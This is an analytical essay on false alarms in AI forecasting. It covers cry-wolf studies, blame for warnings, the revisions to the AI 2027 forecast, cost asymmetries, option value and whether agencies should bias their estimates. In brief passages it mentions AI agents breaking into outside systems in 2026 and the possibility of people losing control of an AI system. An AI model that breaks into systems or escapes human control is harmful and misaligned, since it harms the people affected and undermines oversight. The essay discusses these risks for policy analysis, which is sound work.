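Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether people find out that a warning was false. A player in a token game learns the result of every forecast at once, while a family in Alabama may never find out whether last month's warning was false. The burden of responding also differs. Sheltering in a hallway takes only a few minutes, so people may do it even if they expect nothing to happen, but paying 75 tokens to avoid losing 100 is worthwhile only if the warning is reliable. The tornado studies also measured different outcomes, since Simmons and Sutter counted casualties while the surveys asked people what they had done. A small effect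 on behaviour might be detectable in nineteen years of deaths but not in a survey.

The studies suggest that false alarms have a moderate effect on whether people ignore later warnings, and that the effect grows when failures are visible, responding is burdensome and the warning doesn't include a probability. Warnings about AI often have all three features. They attract press coverage, so people remember them, and acting on them may mean delaying a product or passing a law. But a government might hear only five or six serious warnings about AI in a decade, each taking years to resolve, and none of these studies shows how people learn from so few cases.

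### Fear of blame

Concern about false alarms can also stop people from giving warnings. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and three colleagues ran ten studies, with 5,342 participants, on why people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters. In one study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts on biological threats who saw a 5% chance that a virus capable of killing millions would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, knowing the money would go to waste if the virus never emerged. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 when the public would know their names and 5.25 when they could stay anonymous.

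Caviola and colleagues tested whether low probability was the cause by presenting 498 elected local officials in the United States with one of two threats to their municipality's revenue. Some officials had a 1% chance of losing $100 million and the rest a 99% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected loss was almost the same. Officials with the unlikely threat were keener to publish their warning anonymously, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

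In another study, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences considered warning governments and the public about two risks from AI. The risks were equally important to prepare for, but one was unlikely and severe, and the other was likely and moderate. The researchers worried more about criticism when warning of the unlikely risk, with an average of 3.56 compared with 2.96 for the likely one. Governments get much of their advice about AI from such researchers. If these researchers keep quiet about unlikely dangers, official estimates could understate those dangers even when the officials who write them are unbiased.

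The fear seems realistic. People judged a warning less justified when the disaster had not happened, even though the person who gave it could not have known the outcome. Caviola and colleagues also found this bias in a sample of judges and lawyers. But when a disaster did not occur, people found the person who had warned of it more trustworthy and less blameworthy if that person had said how unlikely it was. People were also much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if someone else had already done so, which makes the first warning the hardest to get.

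These studies measured blame in imagined situations, not whether people ignored the next warning. A resident who is furious with the weather service about a false alarm can still take shelter when the next warning comes. The results do suggest that an individual adviser has a private reason to stay silent, because whoever raises a false alarm takes the blame for it, while the harm from a miss is spread across everyone. Such an adviser would set the threshold for warning higher than the public's losses from false alarms and misses justify.

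### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The best-known AI forecast to be accused of crying wolf is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its title misled people from the start. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, none of the scenario's authors had been confident that the decisive advances would come in 2027. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, and it had been his median when work on the scenario began. He later explained that the team had thought about moving the story back a year but decided that this would take too long and change little of substance. A footnote on the website gave the later date.

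The scenario was therefore an honest warning about something its best-known author thought would probably not happen by the end of 2027. Caviola's work suggests that stating a probability should limit blame, but a footnote can't do much to limit it when the title names a year. Kokotajlo defended the title by arguing that the alternatives would have attracted less attention, which is probably true.

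The predicted dates then moved later. By November 2025, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that human-level AI is near, responded with *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt that the authors had misled him. Marcus argued that the United States had built its national policy on an idea that lacked sound analysis, and that AI with human-level general ability would not arrive during President Trump's second term.

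In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" the timeline. The AI Futures Project replied that several papers had compared the old mode (the most likely year) with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

After that, the forecast dates began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates once more. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) announced that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately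 slowed development. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than replace its automated ones with the best human team in the world.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | Median 2028 |
| August 2025 | Same | Median end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | Same | Median December 2030 |
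| April 2026 | AI that a company values above all its human programmers | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Same | Likely in 2027 |

The rows track different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but the change of direction is clear. The last revision was mainly a response to METR's investigation of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland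 and colleagues put that five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

This evidence is recent and thin in places. 凤凰网 notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, that METR itself called the 80% a guess, and that the published report omits the evidence for one of its main conclusions. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors. They also made a stronger claim about 2027 by saying "likely" than they did in 2025, so being wrong would count against them more.

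### What credibility the authors lost

Marcus and Krishnan were reacting to a revised forecast, more than a year before the date in the scenario's title had passed. As of December 2026, the scenario's main events could still happen on time. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. That delay would not make the scenario a fantasy. Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives, and an audience that treats each revision as an admission of failure gives them a reason to stop revising.

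The authors never had Marcus's trust to lose, since he had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out. Some in the White House were also sceptical before the public postponement. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, reported in August that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had come out against the "doomers", as critics call people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Krishnan's anger is the clearest sign of lost credibility with an official, but the report of it comes from Marcus, who doesn't identify any decision that it changed.

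Belief in the *AI 2027* scenario had not led the White House to adopt the policies its authors wanted either. Vice-President JD Vance had mentioned the scenario publicly, but when an interviewer raised pausing AI development, he said he didn't know and wondered whether China would carry on while the United States stopped. An official can accept a forecast completely and draw the opposite conclusion about policy, so a later loss of belief may affect policy less than it appears to.

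Elsewhere, the forecasters kept their audience. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, welcomed Kokotajlo back to its podcast in 2026 to discuss the team's new proposal for openness between the United States and China about AI research. 凤凰网 reported the November forecast within two days and treated his change of mind as news. Press attention is a poor measure of trust, because newspapers also like to cover forecasters who keep changing their dates. Better evidence would come from asking the same officials before and after the postponement how they would respond to a new warning, but apparently nobody has done so. From what is known, the postponement seems to have damaged trust only among people who were already sceptical and perhaps a few officials, and the next warning still got a hearing.

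Marcus has since made a broader argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, where he fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when human-level AI really does arrive. But he mainly complains that governments believed the forecasts too readily. He argues that talk of imminent, world-changing AI made the companies rich and persuaded the US government that it had to have their systems, even for war. Officials who fought to get the technology were clearly not ignoring the forecasters. They may do so later, once the promised systems fail to appear, but the harm Marcus describes in most detail occurred while people still believed the warning.

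People can also dismiss a forecast as exaggerated when it is actually too low. When Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, many readers accused the article of repeating company hype. Eighteen months later, its numerical forecasts for the end of 2026 had turned out too cautious. If audiences judge forecasters by how alarming they sound, an agency can't protect its credibility simply by being accurate. AI's visible progress may help, because people who see new abilities every few months are less likely to conclude that the whole subject was a false alarm, even if a predicted milestone arrives late. But years of useful and apparently harmless products could convince them that the danger was imaginary.

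### How many false alarms a wolf is worth

Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers' forecasts, thinks people are far too afraid of false alarms. Using the story of the boy who cried wolf, she argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a wasted run up the hill, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one wolf. This agrees with the threshold rule for warnings, under which the shepherd should shout whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 1%. Grace objects to the idea that people who worry about AI get only one chance to raise the alarm and must save it for an undeniable danger. She would rather collect and score a person's or movement's predictions, so that a single unfulfilled warning counts for no more than it should.

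Her figure of 99 depends on people responding as well to the hundredth warning as to the first. To see how much a cry-wolf effect would change it, suppose that each run is a loss of 1, each prevented attack is a gain of 100, and one warning in ten is right. Responding to a later warning is then worth 9 on average, because a one in ten chance of gaining 100 is worth 10 and the run takes away 1. If a false alarm makes the village one percentage point less likely to respond to each of the next ten warnings, it does further harm of 0.9. Its total harm rises from 1 to 1.9, and the acceptable number of false alarms falls from 99 to about 52. With a drop of five points, the harm is 5.5 and the number is 18. Even with a fairly strong effect, the acceptable number is much higher than most people would tolerate, although these figures are invented and nobody has measured the effect for AI.

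One reply to Grace is that the neighbours who answer the alarm don't own the sheep. A missed wolf might be 100 times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd, but only 10 times as bad for the neighbours. The shepherd would still find the twentieth false alarm worth raising, but the neighbours would not find it worth answering, and nobody would come at the twenty-first warning even if there were a wolf.

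Suppose the shepherd shouts on 100 evenings. The chance of a wolf is 2% on 90 of them and 30% on the other 10, and the shepherd is right to want help every time. On average 4.8 wolves come, so a shout means a wolf less than 5% of the time. Neighbours who think preventing an attack is worth ten times the trouble of coming need the chance to be at least 10%. If every shout sounds the same, they will sensibly stay at home every time. If the shepherd also shouts the probability, they will come on the ten dangerous evenings and prevent, on average, three of the 4.8 attacks. The shepherd could get the same result by keeping quiet on the other 90 evenings, but would then lose any chance of help on those evenings from a neighbour who cared more about the sheep.

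An agency that tests AI models is often in the shepherd's position. It may consider a disaster a hundred times as bad as a delay, while the company that has to postpone a profitable model considers it ten times as bad or less, because most of the harm would fall on other people. A legal duty would keep the company responding to warnings, at least for a while, but legislators would have to believe them too. Grace's arithmetic still holds for anyone who bears both the cost of responding and the harm from the disaster. How many false alarms other people will tolerate depends on their own costs, and they will stop heeding an agency that ignores this.

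Successful warnings make the problem worse when people mistake them for false alarms. If a regulator persuades a company to repair a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it, people may conclude that the warning was false unless the regulator can show them the flaw.

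## Whether underestimating really costs more

Many people who want governments to prepare for rapid AI progress argue that underestimating it risks more harm than overestimating it. They say a fast advance could do large and lasting harm to a country that isn't ready, while preparing too early wastes a limited amount, much of it recoverable. They also think fast progress is likely enough to matter. They conclude that governments should prepare as if progress will be fast, even if those governments expect it to be slower.

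Sarma and colleagues examine this argument in "The Asymmetry of Costs", a section of their RAND study. To set out the case for preparing early, they compare two surprises. If AI transforms the economy in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems may go into use without safeguards, regulation may be chaotic, and rival countries with better plans may pull ahead. If the transformation comes only in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s has only paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

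One argument against the view that underestimating AI progress does more harm is that overestimating it can lead to compliance costs, barriers to open-source development and lost innovation. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so people tend to give them too little weight. By contrast, a disaster that follows a failure to prepare is vivid, and it is easy to see who was responsible.

Supporters of early preparation mostly count the cost of testers and monitoring, while opponents mostly count the cost of regulation. Both could be right about the measures they have in mind, so whether underestimating does more harm than overestimating depends on what a government would do in response to a higher estimate.

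### Large and lasting harm

The known harm from AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 was mostly limited. The claim that a fast advance could do lasting damage rests largely on events that haven't happened, such as people losing control of an AI system. Uuk and colleagues found the evidence for that risk only "weakly plausible". They still want more investment in testing, because the consequences may be irreversible, while researchers may be able to fix the weaknesses in the evidence. But they don't want this testing to take resources from risks with better evidence.

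They also warn that in the worst scenarios, people may be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it. Much safety regulation improves after accidents, when investigators find out what went wrong and regulators change the rules. A government can't plan to correct an underestimate this way if it might not recover from the first serious failure.

Volcanoes are a useful comparison because researchers have estimated the costs of both kinds of error. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a machine-learning forecast would have saved at several volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the paper assumes that one missed eruption in five causes a catastrophic loss of $20 million and that each false alarm costs $0.5 million. Under these assumptions, an average miss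 costs at least $4 million, eight times as much as a false alarm, and acting on the forecasts would have cut total losses by 36%.

At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, the forecasts would have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms for one eruption. A false alarm there only closes hiking trails and summit access. At Copahue, on the border between Chile and Argentina, a warning can mean evacuating communities and their livestock, so false alarms are a bigger burden. These savings depend on people still obeying the warnings after many false alarms.

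Ardid and colleagues could draw on records of past eruptions and deaths. Nobody has a similar record of catastrophes that followed an underestimate of AI progress, so any figure for the harm from underestimating is an assumption.

### The cost of a false alarm depends on the action

Suppose being unprepared for fast AI progress causes a loss of 100, and preparing for fast progress that doesn't come causes a loss of 10. Each number in the table is the loss compared with the best choice for that future.

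| | Progress is fast | Progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Government prepares | 0 | 10 |
| Government does not prepare | 100 | 0 |

By the threshold rule for warnings, preparing is worthwhile if the probability of fast progress is above 10/110, or about 9%. That threshold might apply to hiring testers. For a heavy regulation that does 60 units of harm if premature, the threshold rises to 60/160, or 37.5%. An official who sees a 20% chance of fast progress should therefore hire the testers and oppose the regulation, although the forecast and the harm from being unprepared are the same in both decisions.

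The cost ratio is 10 for the testers and less than 2 for the regulation. A single estimate of AI progress may inform dozens of actions, each with its own cost ratio, so no single ratio applies to the estimate. The thresholds also rise if preparation works only partly. If each measure prevented half of the harm, the thresholds would be 17% for the testers and 55% for the regulation.

Comparing an action only with doing nothing can also mislead. Suppose the testers prevent 40 of the 100 units of harm, while the regulation prevents all of it. At a 40% chance of fast progress, the average loss is 40 units with no action, 36 with the regulation and 30 with the testers. The regulation is better than doing nothing but worse than the testers, and it becomes the best choice only when the chance of fast progress exceeds about 45%.

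### How much precaution the argument can justify

Sarma and colleagues warn that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precautionary spending, because people can defend any measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. But a measure is justified only by the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a catastrophe would do harm worth 1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected harm is 100. Each package of safety measures costs 10 and halves the remaining risk. The first package reduces the expected harm by 50, the second by 25 and the third by 12.5. The government should stop at three, because a fourth would reduce it by only 6.25. This holds even though the expected harm that remains, 12.5, is more than the price of another package.

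If the catastrophe did a million times as much harm, the same calculation would justify up to 23 packages, far more than three but still a finite number. The limit disappears if the harm is infinite, as some people come close to claiming when they count everyone who might ever live as a victim of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of an eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

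Governments rarely use infinities. A more practical problem is that nobody can measure whether the tenth package halves the remaining risk, so an agency that wants a larger budget can always say it does.

### When harms and laws are both hard to undo

A government that is unsure about AI progress can also wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea of option value for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Building is permanent, but an owner who waits can still build next year. Option value is the extra benefit of waiting if the owner will know more by then.

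Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the future benefits of building and of leaving the land alone, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average result for an owner who learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the result for one who must choose using today's averages. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. In a 1994 book, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck described a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises. Fisher shows that their option value is the same as the environmental one.

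Option value can support either side of the AI debate. A company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which is a reason to delay the release. But a law may also be hard to repeal once firms have reorganised around it, so the same reasoning can favour delaying regulation. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes this conflict in pollution policy, where unrecoverable policy costs are a reason to wait and lasting environmental damage is a reason to act now.

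Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that fast progress has a 50% chance and a premature regulation does 60 units of harm, and that the government will know the true pace in a year. Regulating now does 30 units of harm on average. If a year's delay does 20 units of harm when progress is fast, waiting does only 10 on average, so the government should wait, even though regulating now is much better than never regulating. If the delay does 80 units of harm, waiting does 40 on average, and the government should regulate now. But if the regulation expires after a year unless legislators renew it, and an unnecessary year does only 12 units of harm, regulating now does 6 on average, which is less than waiting does in either case.

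Pindyck also calculates how strongly uncertainty can favour waiting. In a simple version of the model, a government can pay a one-time, unrecoverable cost to end emissions of a pollutant, while the harm from each unit of pollution changes randomly over time. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits gives a level of harm at which to act. Uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1), where

γ = ½ − α/σ² + √((α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²)

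Here r is the discount rate, α is the average growth of the harm and σ is its volatility. With a discount rate of 4%, no average growth and volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the ordinary level. With volatility of 40%, it should wait until the harm is about 3.7 times the ordinary level.

This result fits AI imperfectly because, in the model, harm changes smoothly and the government can act as soon as harm reaches the trigger. AI capabilities may jump, and a regulator that needs 30 months to prepare can't act immediately. Still, the model gives a reason not to assume that more uncertainty always calls for more precaution. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that in environmental policy, unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often matter more than the permanence of the damage.

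Waiting is useful only if decision-makers learn something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original argument for waiting assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. If people discover AI's harms mainly by using AI, a government that delays its use may learn very little.

### What economic models recommend

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning requires only time. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then can't switch back. The annual damage in those sectors ranges from one to five times their output.

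With these numbers, the best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The planner's estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming falls with each year without one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly, because the possible damage grows with its power while a short delay gives up only a small part of its very large future benefits. A planner who underestimated the pace of AI progress would therefore adopt AI too quickly, which supports the asymmetry argument. But the result depends on the damage growing in step with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, or if early use helps people learn.

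Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies what happens when people can learn only through use. The model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, with probability μ. The second period counts for a fraction δ of the first. If the planner adopts AI everywhere, any harm becomes visible, and the planner can stop using it. Full adoption is then worthwhile if

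b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The last term is the value of continuing with AI after it has proved safe. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt AI only if the probability of harm was below 25%. Learning through use raises this limit to 39%. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the formula for this limit where the payoffs give a plus. The 39% figure corrects this.) If the planner can't withdraw AI, full adoption is best only when the probability of harm is below 15%, and at 20% the planner should adopt AI at a little over two thirds of full scale.

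The value of caution depends on whether people can reverse the adoption of AI and on how they learn about its harms, both of which probably vary between uses. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic tool that performs badly, and it may need to use the tool on real patients to find out how well it works. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people make weapons before releasing it, and no one can undo the release.

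Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning through both time and use. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may ignore some of the harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date and is adjusted as evidence arrives. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

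The guarantee covers uncertainty about how the company learns and what it wants, but not mistakes in the regulator's starting beliefs about the danger. Those beliefs determine where the cap is, so a regulator with a poor estimate of the danger would enforce the wrong cap.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. The model's main case assumes that this risk is 1% after ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones values a life at $10 million, a standard figure for US agencies, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response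 to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

The best amount to spend on reducing the risk varies widely with the assumptions. Across 10 million simulations with different values, it averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. Zero is best when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Under Jones's approximate formula, with the other assumptions unchanged, the best amount is zero if the risk is below about a third of one per cent.

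In this model, a twofold error about the size of the risk changes the best level of spending more than a fourfold error about its timing. Halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% cuts the best level from 15.8% of GDP a year to 8.3%, while moving the danger from five years away to 20 cuts it from 16.9% to 10.2%. A treasury with a perfect forecast of AI capabilities could therefore still have little idea how much to spend.

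### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

Most recent forecasts put the probability of fast progress well above the 9% threshold. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power place the arrival of human-level AI in the 2030s, and that some company leaders expect it within one to four years. They also rate the reliability of specific dates as low, because such forecasts have no track record. An official could reasonably doubt that the probability of fast progress by a given date exceeds 37.5%, but putting it below 9% would require unusual confidence in slow progress.

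Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to a different number, the probability that AI causes human extinction, which they argue forecasters have no sound way to estimate. No past event resembles extinction by AI, so forecasters can't work as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. They also lack a theory comparable to the physics that astronomers use, along with observations of thousands of small impacts, to calculate the risk from asteroids, so they have to rely on personal judgment. In the 2022 forecasting contest on threats to humanity, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

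A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second greatly exaggerates very rare dangers, but with a standard scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

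If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the experts' median estimate comes to about 0.4% per decade, and the superforecasters' to about 0.05%. Under Jones's approximate formula, the first rate would justify some spending and the second would justify none.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful to governments, because milestones happen often enough for forecasters to build a record. Their objection is therefore weaker against the claim that progress may be fast than against the claim that fast progress would be catastrophic. The asymmetry argument depends on both claims. Suppose fast progress has a 40% chance. If an unprepared country would then suffer severe harm half the time, the overall chance of that harm is 20%, and the testers are worth hiring. If it would suffer the harm only one time in 20, the overall chance is 2%, and they are not. Better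 forecasts of capability can't establish whether severe harm would follow half the time or one time in 20.

### Choosing the best worst case

Law professor Tokson (2024) replies in the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have long regulated dangers they couldn't quantify, including climate change and pandemics. Tokson recommends "maximin" for such cases, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. By this rule, regulation is justified without a precise probability if a technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe and regulation reduces that risk.

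Tokson also thinks forecasters can do better than guess. They could separately estimate the chances that someone builds superintelligent AI, that its goals conflict with ours and that it then destroys humanity, and multiply the three. History offers some guidance on each, such as the record of species that humans have driven to extinction. But multiplying the estimates compounds their uncertainty. If each chance could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the product ranges from 0.1% to 12.5%, which is about as wide as the disagreement in the forecasting contest.

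Under maximin, an official using the two-by-two table always chooses to prepare, because the worst result of preparing is a loss of 10, or 60 for the heavy regulation, while the worst result of not preparing is a loss of 100. The choice is the same whether the chance of fast progress is 50% or one in a million. To avoid this, Tokson limits the rule to "nontrivial" risks. But an official needs at least a rough probability to decide whether a risk is trivial, and maximin was supposed to make probabilities unnecessary.

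The result of applying maximin also depends on which disasters people include. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If heavy regulation left a country with a few fragile AI developers and no defence against a leaked model, its worst case might be a loss of 120. Maximin would then rule out the regulation, however unlikely that outcome was. If both policies have human extinction as their worst case, maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

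Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms it prevents. That comparison again depends on probabilities. A reader pointed out a similar difficulty in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay: if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, so they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't show which error would do more harm.

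Narayanan and Kapoor, like Sarma and colleagues, favour measures that are useful in many possible futures, although Sarma and colleagues want safety policy to assume the faster of the plausible timelines. The same reader asked whether such measures should also be sufficient if the risk is high. In the example with three options, the testers are worth having when fast progress has a modest probability, but if progress is fast, they still leave 60 of the 100 units of harm.

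## Whether official estimates should be biased on purpose

If underestimating AI progress does more harm than overestimating it, at least for some decisions, somebody has to allow for the difference. The officials who decide what to buy or restrict could do it themselves, or the agency that writes the estimate could do it for them by publishing a figure above its central belief. The quantile rule gives the size of that shift for a forecaster who bears the consequences of every error. A government agency's position is different because other people read its number, doubt it and use it for their own purposes.

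### Correcting an estimate and biasing it

An agency can have good reason to raise its estimates even if it thinks underestimating is no more harmful than overestimating. Suppose its last three forecasts of the time horizon were too low by factors of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, a geometric average of about 1.5. If the agency thinks the same fault is still at work, it should raise its next forecast from 40 hours to 59. If it thinks half of the shortfall (on a logarithmic scale) was bad luck, it should publish 49. Either change corrects for past errors, and the same reasoning would lead the agency to lower its forecasts if they had been too high. *AI 2027*, for example, overestimated progress in 2025, which ran at about two thirds of the predicted pace, so there was reason to lower its later forecasts.

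Suppose the agency's best estimate is 49 hours, but it publishes 95 because an underestimate would do four times as much harm as an equal overestimate. The agency is then deliberately biasing its forecast. If it only corrected its median forecast, and the correction worked, about half of later outcomes would fall on each side of the forecast. An agency that biases its forecasts to reflect the four-to-one ratio expects about 80 in 100 to be too high, and does not plan to change that.

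Correcting for past errors can push an estimate too high. One acceleration caused many of the low forecasts after 2024, so ten of them may be little more evidence of bias than one. If an agency has built the faster pace into its model and then multiplies the result by its average past error, it corrects for the same acceleration twice. Todd avoided this by finding and fixing the two mistakes behind the low forecasts.

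### The case for deliberate bias

The argument for going further needs four premises:

1. One kind of error costs more than the other.
2. Readers act on the number as printed.
3. The agency knows its readers' costs well enough to choose the shift.
4. The shift still works once readers know about it.

A smoke detector roughly meets all four conditions. Its maker sets it to go off too easily because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm over burnt toast. The household hears only the alarm, the stakes are similar for most households, and people who know that burnt toast can set it off usually still get up to look.

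For AI, whether one error does more harm than the other depends on what a government would do with the estimate. Even where underestimating is clearly more harmful, an agency that wants to bias its figure must still show that the other three premises hold.

### Readers who subtract

A two-line model shows what happens when readers know about a fixed shift:

published figure = central belief + shift

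reader's figure = published figure − shift

If the agency's estimate is 40 hours and it publishes 78, a reader who knows the shift is 38 hours will subtract it and get 40. The bias affects only readers who don't know about it. If a share n of readers take the figure at face value and the rest correct for it, readers on average act on the agency's estimate plus n times the shift. Suppose the agency wants readers to prepare for 60 hours on average, and a quarter of them take the figure at face value. It then has to add 80 hours and publish 120. A quarter of its readers prepare for 120 hours, the rest prepare for 40, and nobody prepares for 60. If only one reader in ten takes the figure at face value, the agency has to publish 240.

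Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, prove a general version of this. An adviser who wants a higher response than the facts support, and whose audience includes some credulous people, uses inflated language. Sophisticated readers work out the truth, but the adviser still gets exactly the average response they wanted, entirely by misleading the credulous. The paper's examples are stock analysts who recommend shares too warmly and professors who write inflated recommendation letters for their students. Kartik and colleagues see the result as a possible reason for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business. The result is awkward for a public agency, because it would mislead the readers least able to check its work.

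Their main result also requires a scale with no upper limit. On a scale with a maximum, such as a test score, the adviser can reveal the truth only up to some point below the top. An agency that adds 15 points to every forecast would have to report both an expected 88% and an expected 98% as 100%, so its readers couldn't tell them apart.

The agency does worse if no reader is naive and there is no penalty for exaggerating. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in 1982. Suppose readers consider every horizon from 0 to 100 hours equally likely, and they know the agency wants them to act as if the true figure were 10 hours longer. If readers believed exact numbers, the agency would always add 10, so they can't believe them. The most the agency can credibly tell them is whether the horizon is below or above 30 hours. Readers then act on the midpoint, which is 15 or 65. An agency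 that knows the horizon is exactly 30 would like them to act on 40, which is 25 hours from either midpoint, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Readers aren't misled on average, but they lose nearly all the detail that an unbiased agency could have given them.

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, find that when a reader might be naive, the adviser inflates the language and the resulting action is biased, but the message is more precise than if everyone were known to be sophisticated. Exaggeration is risky in this case because it may push a naive reader further than the adviser wants.

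In practice, readers rarely know the size of the shift and can't easily infer it. Schmidt and colleagues showed that a forecaster's loss function can't be recovered from a record of forecasts and outcomes. In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, even a forecaster who treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad may publish a biased figure, because the forecast changes policy. Readers therefore have to guess, which also hurts agencies that publish unbiased figures. A reader who has learned to halve official figures will turn an unbiased estimate of 40 hours into 20, which is the kind of underestimate the bias was supposed to prevent.

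### Readers with different costs

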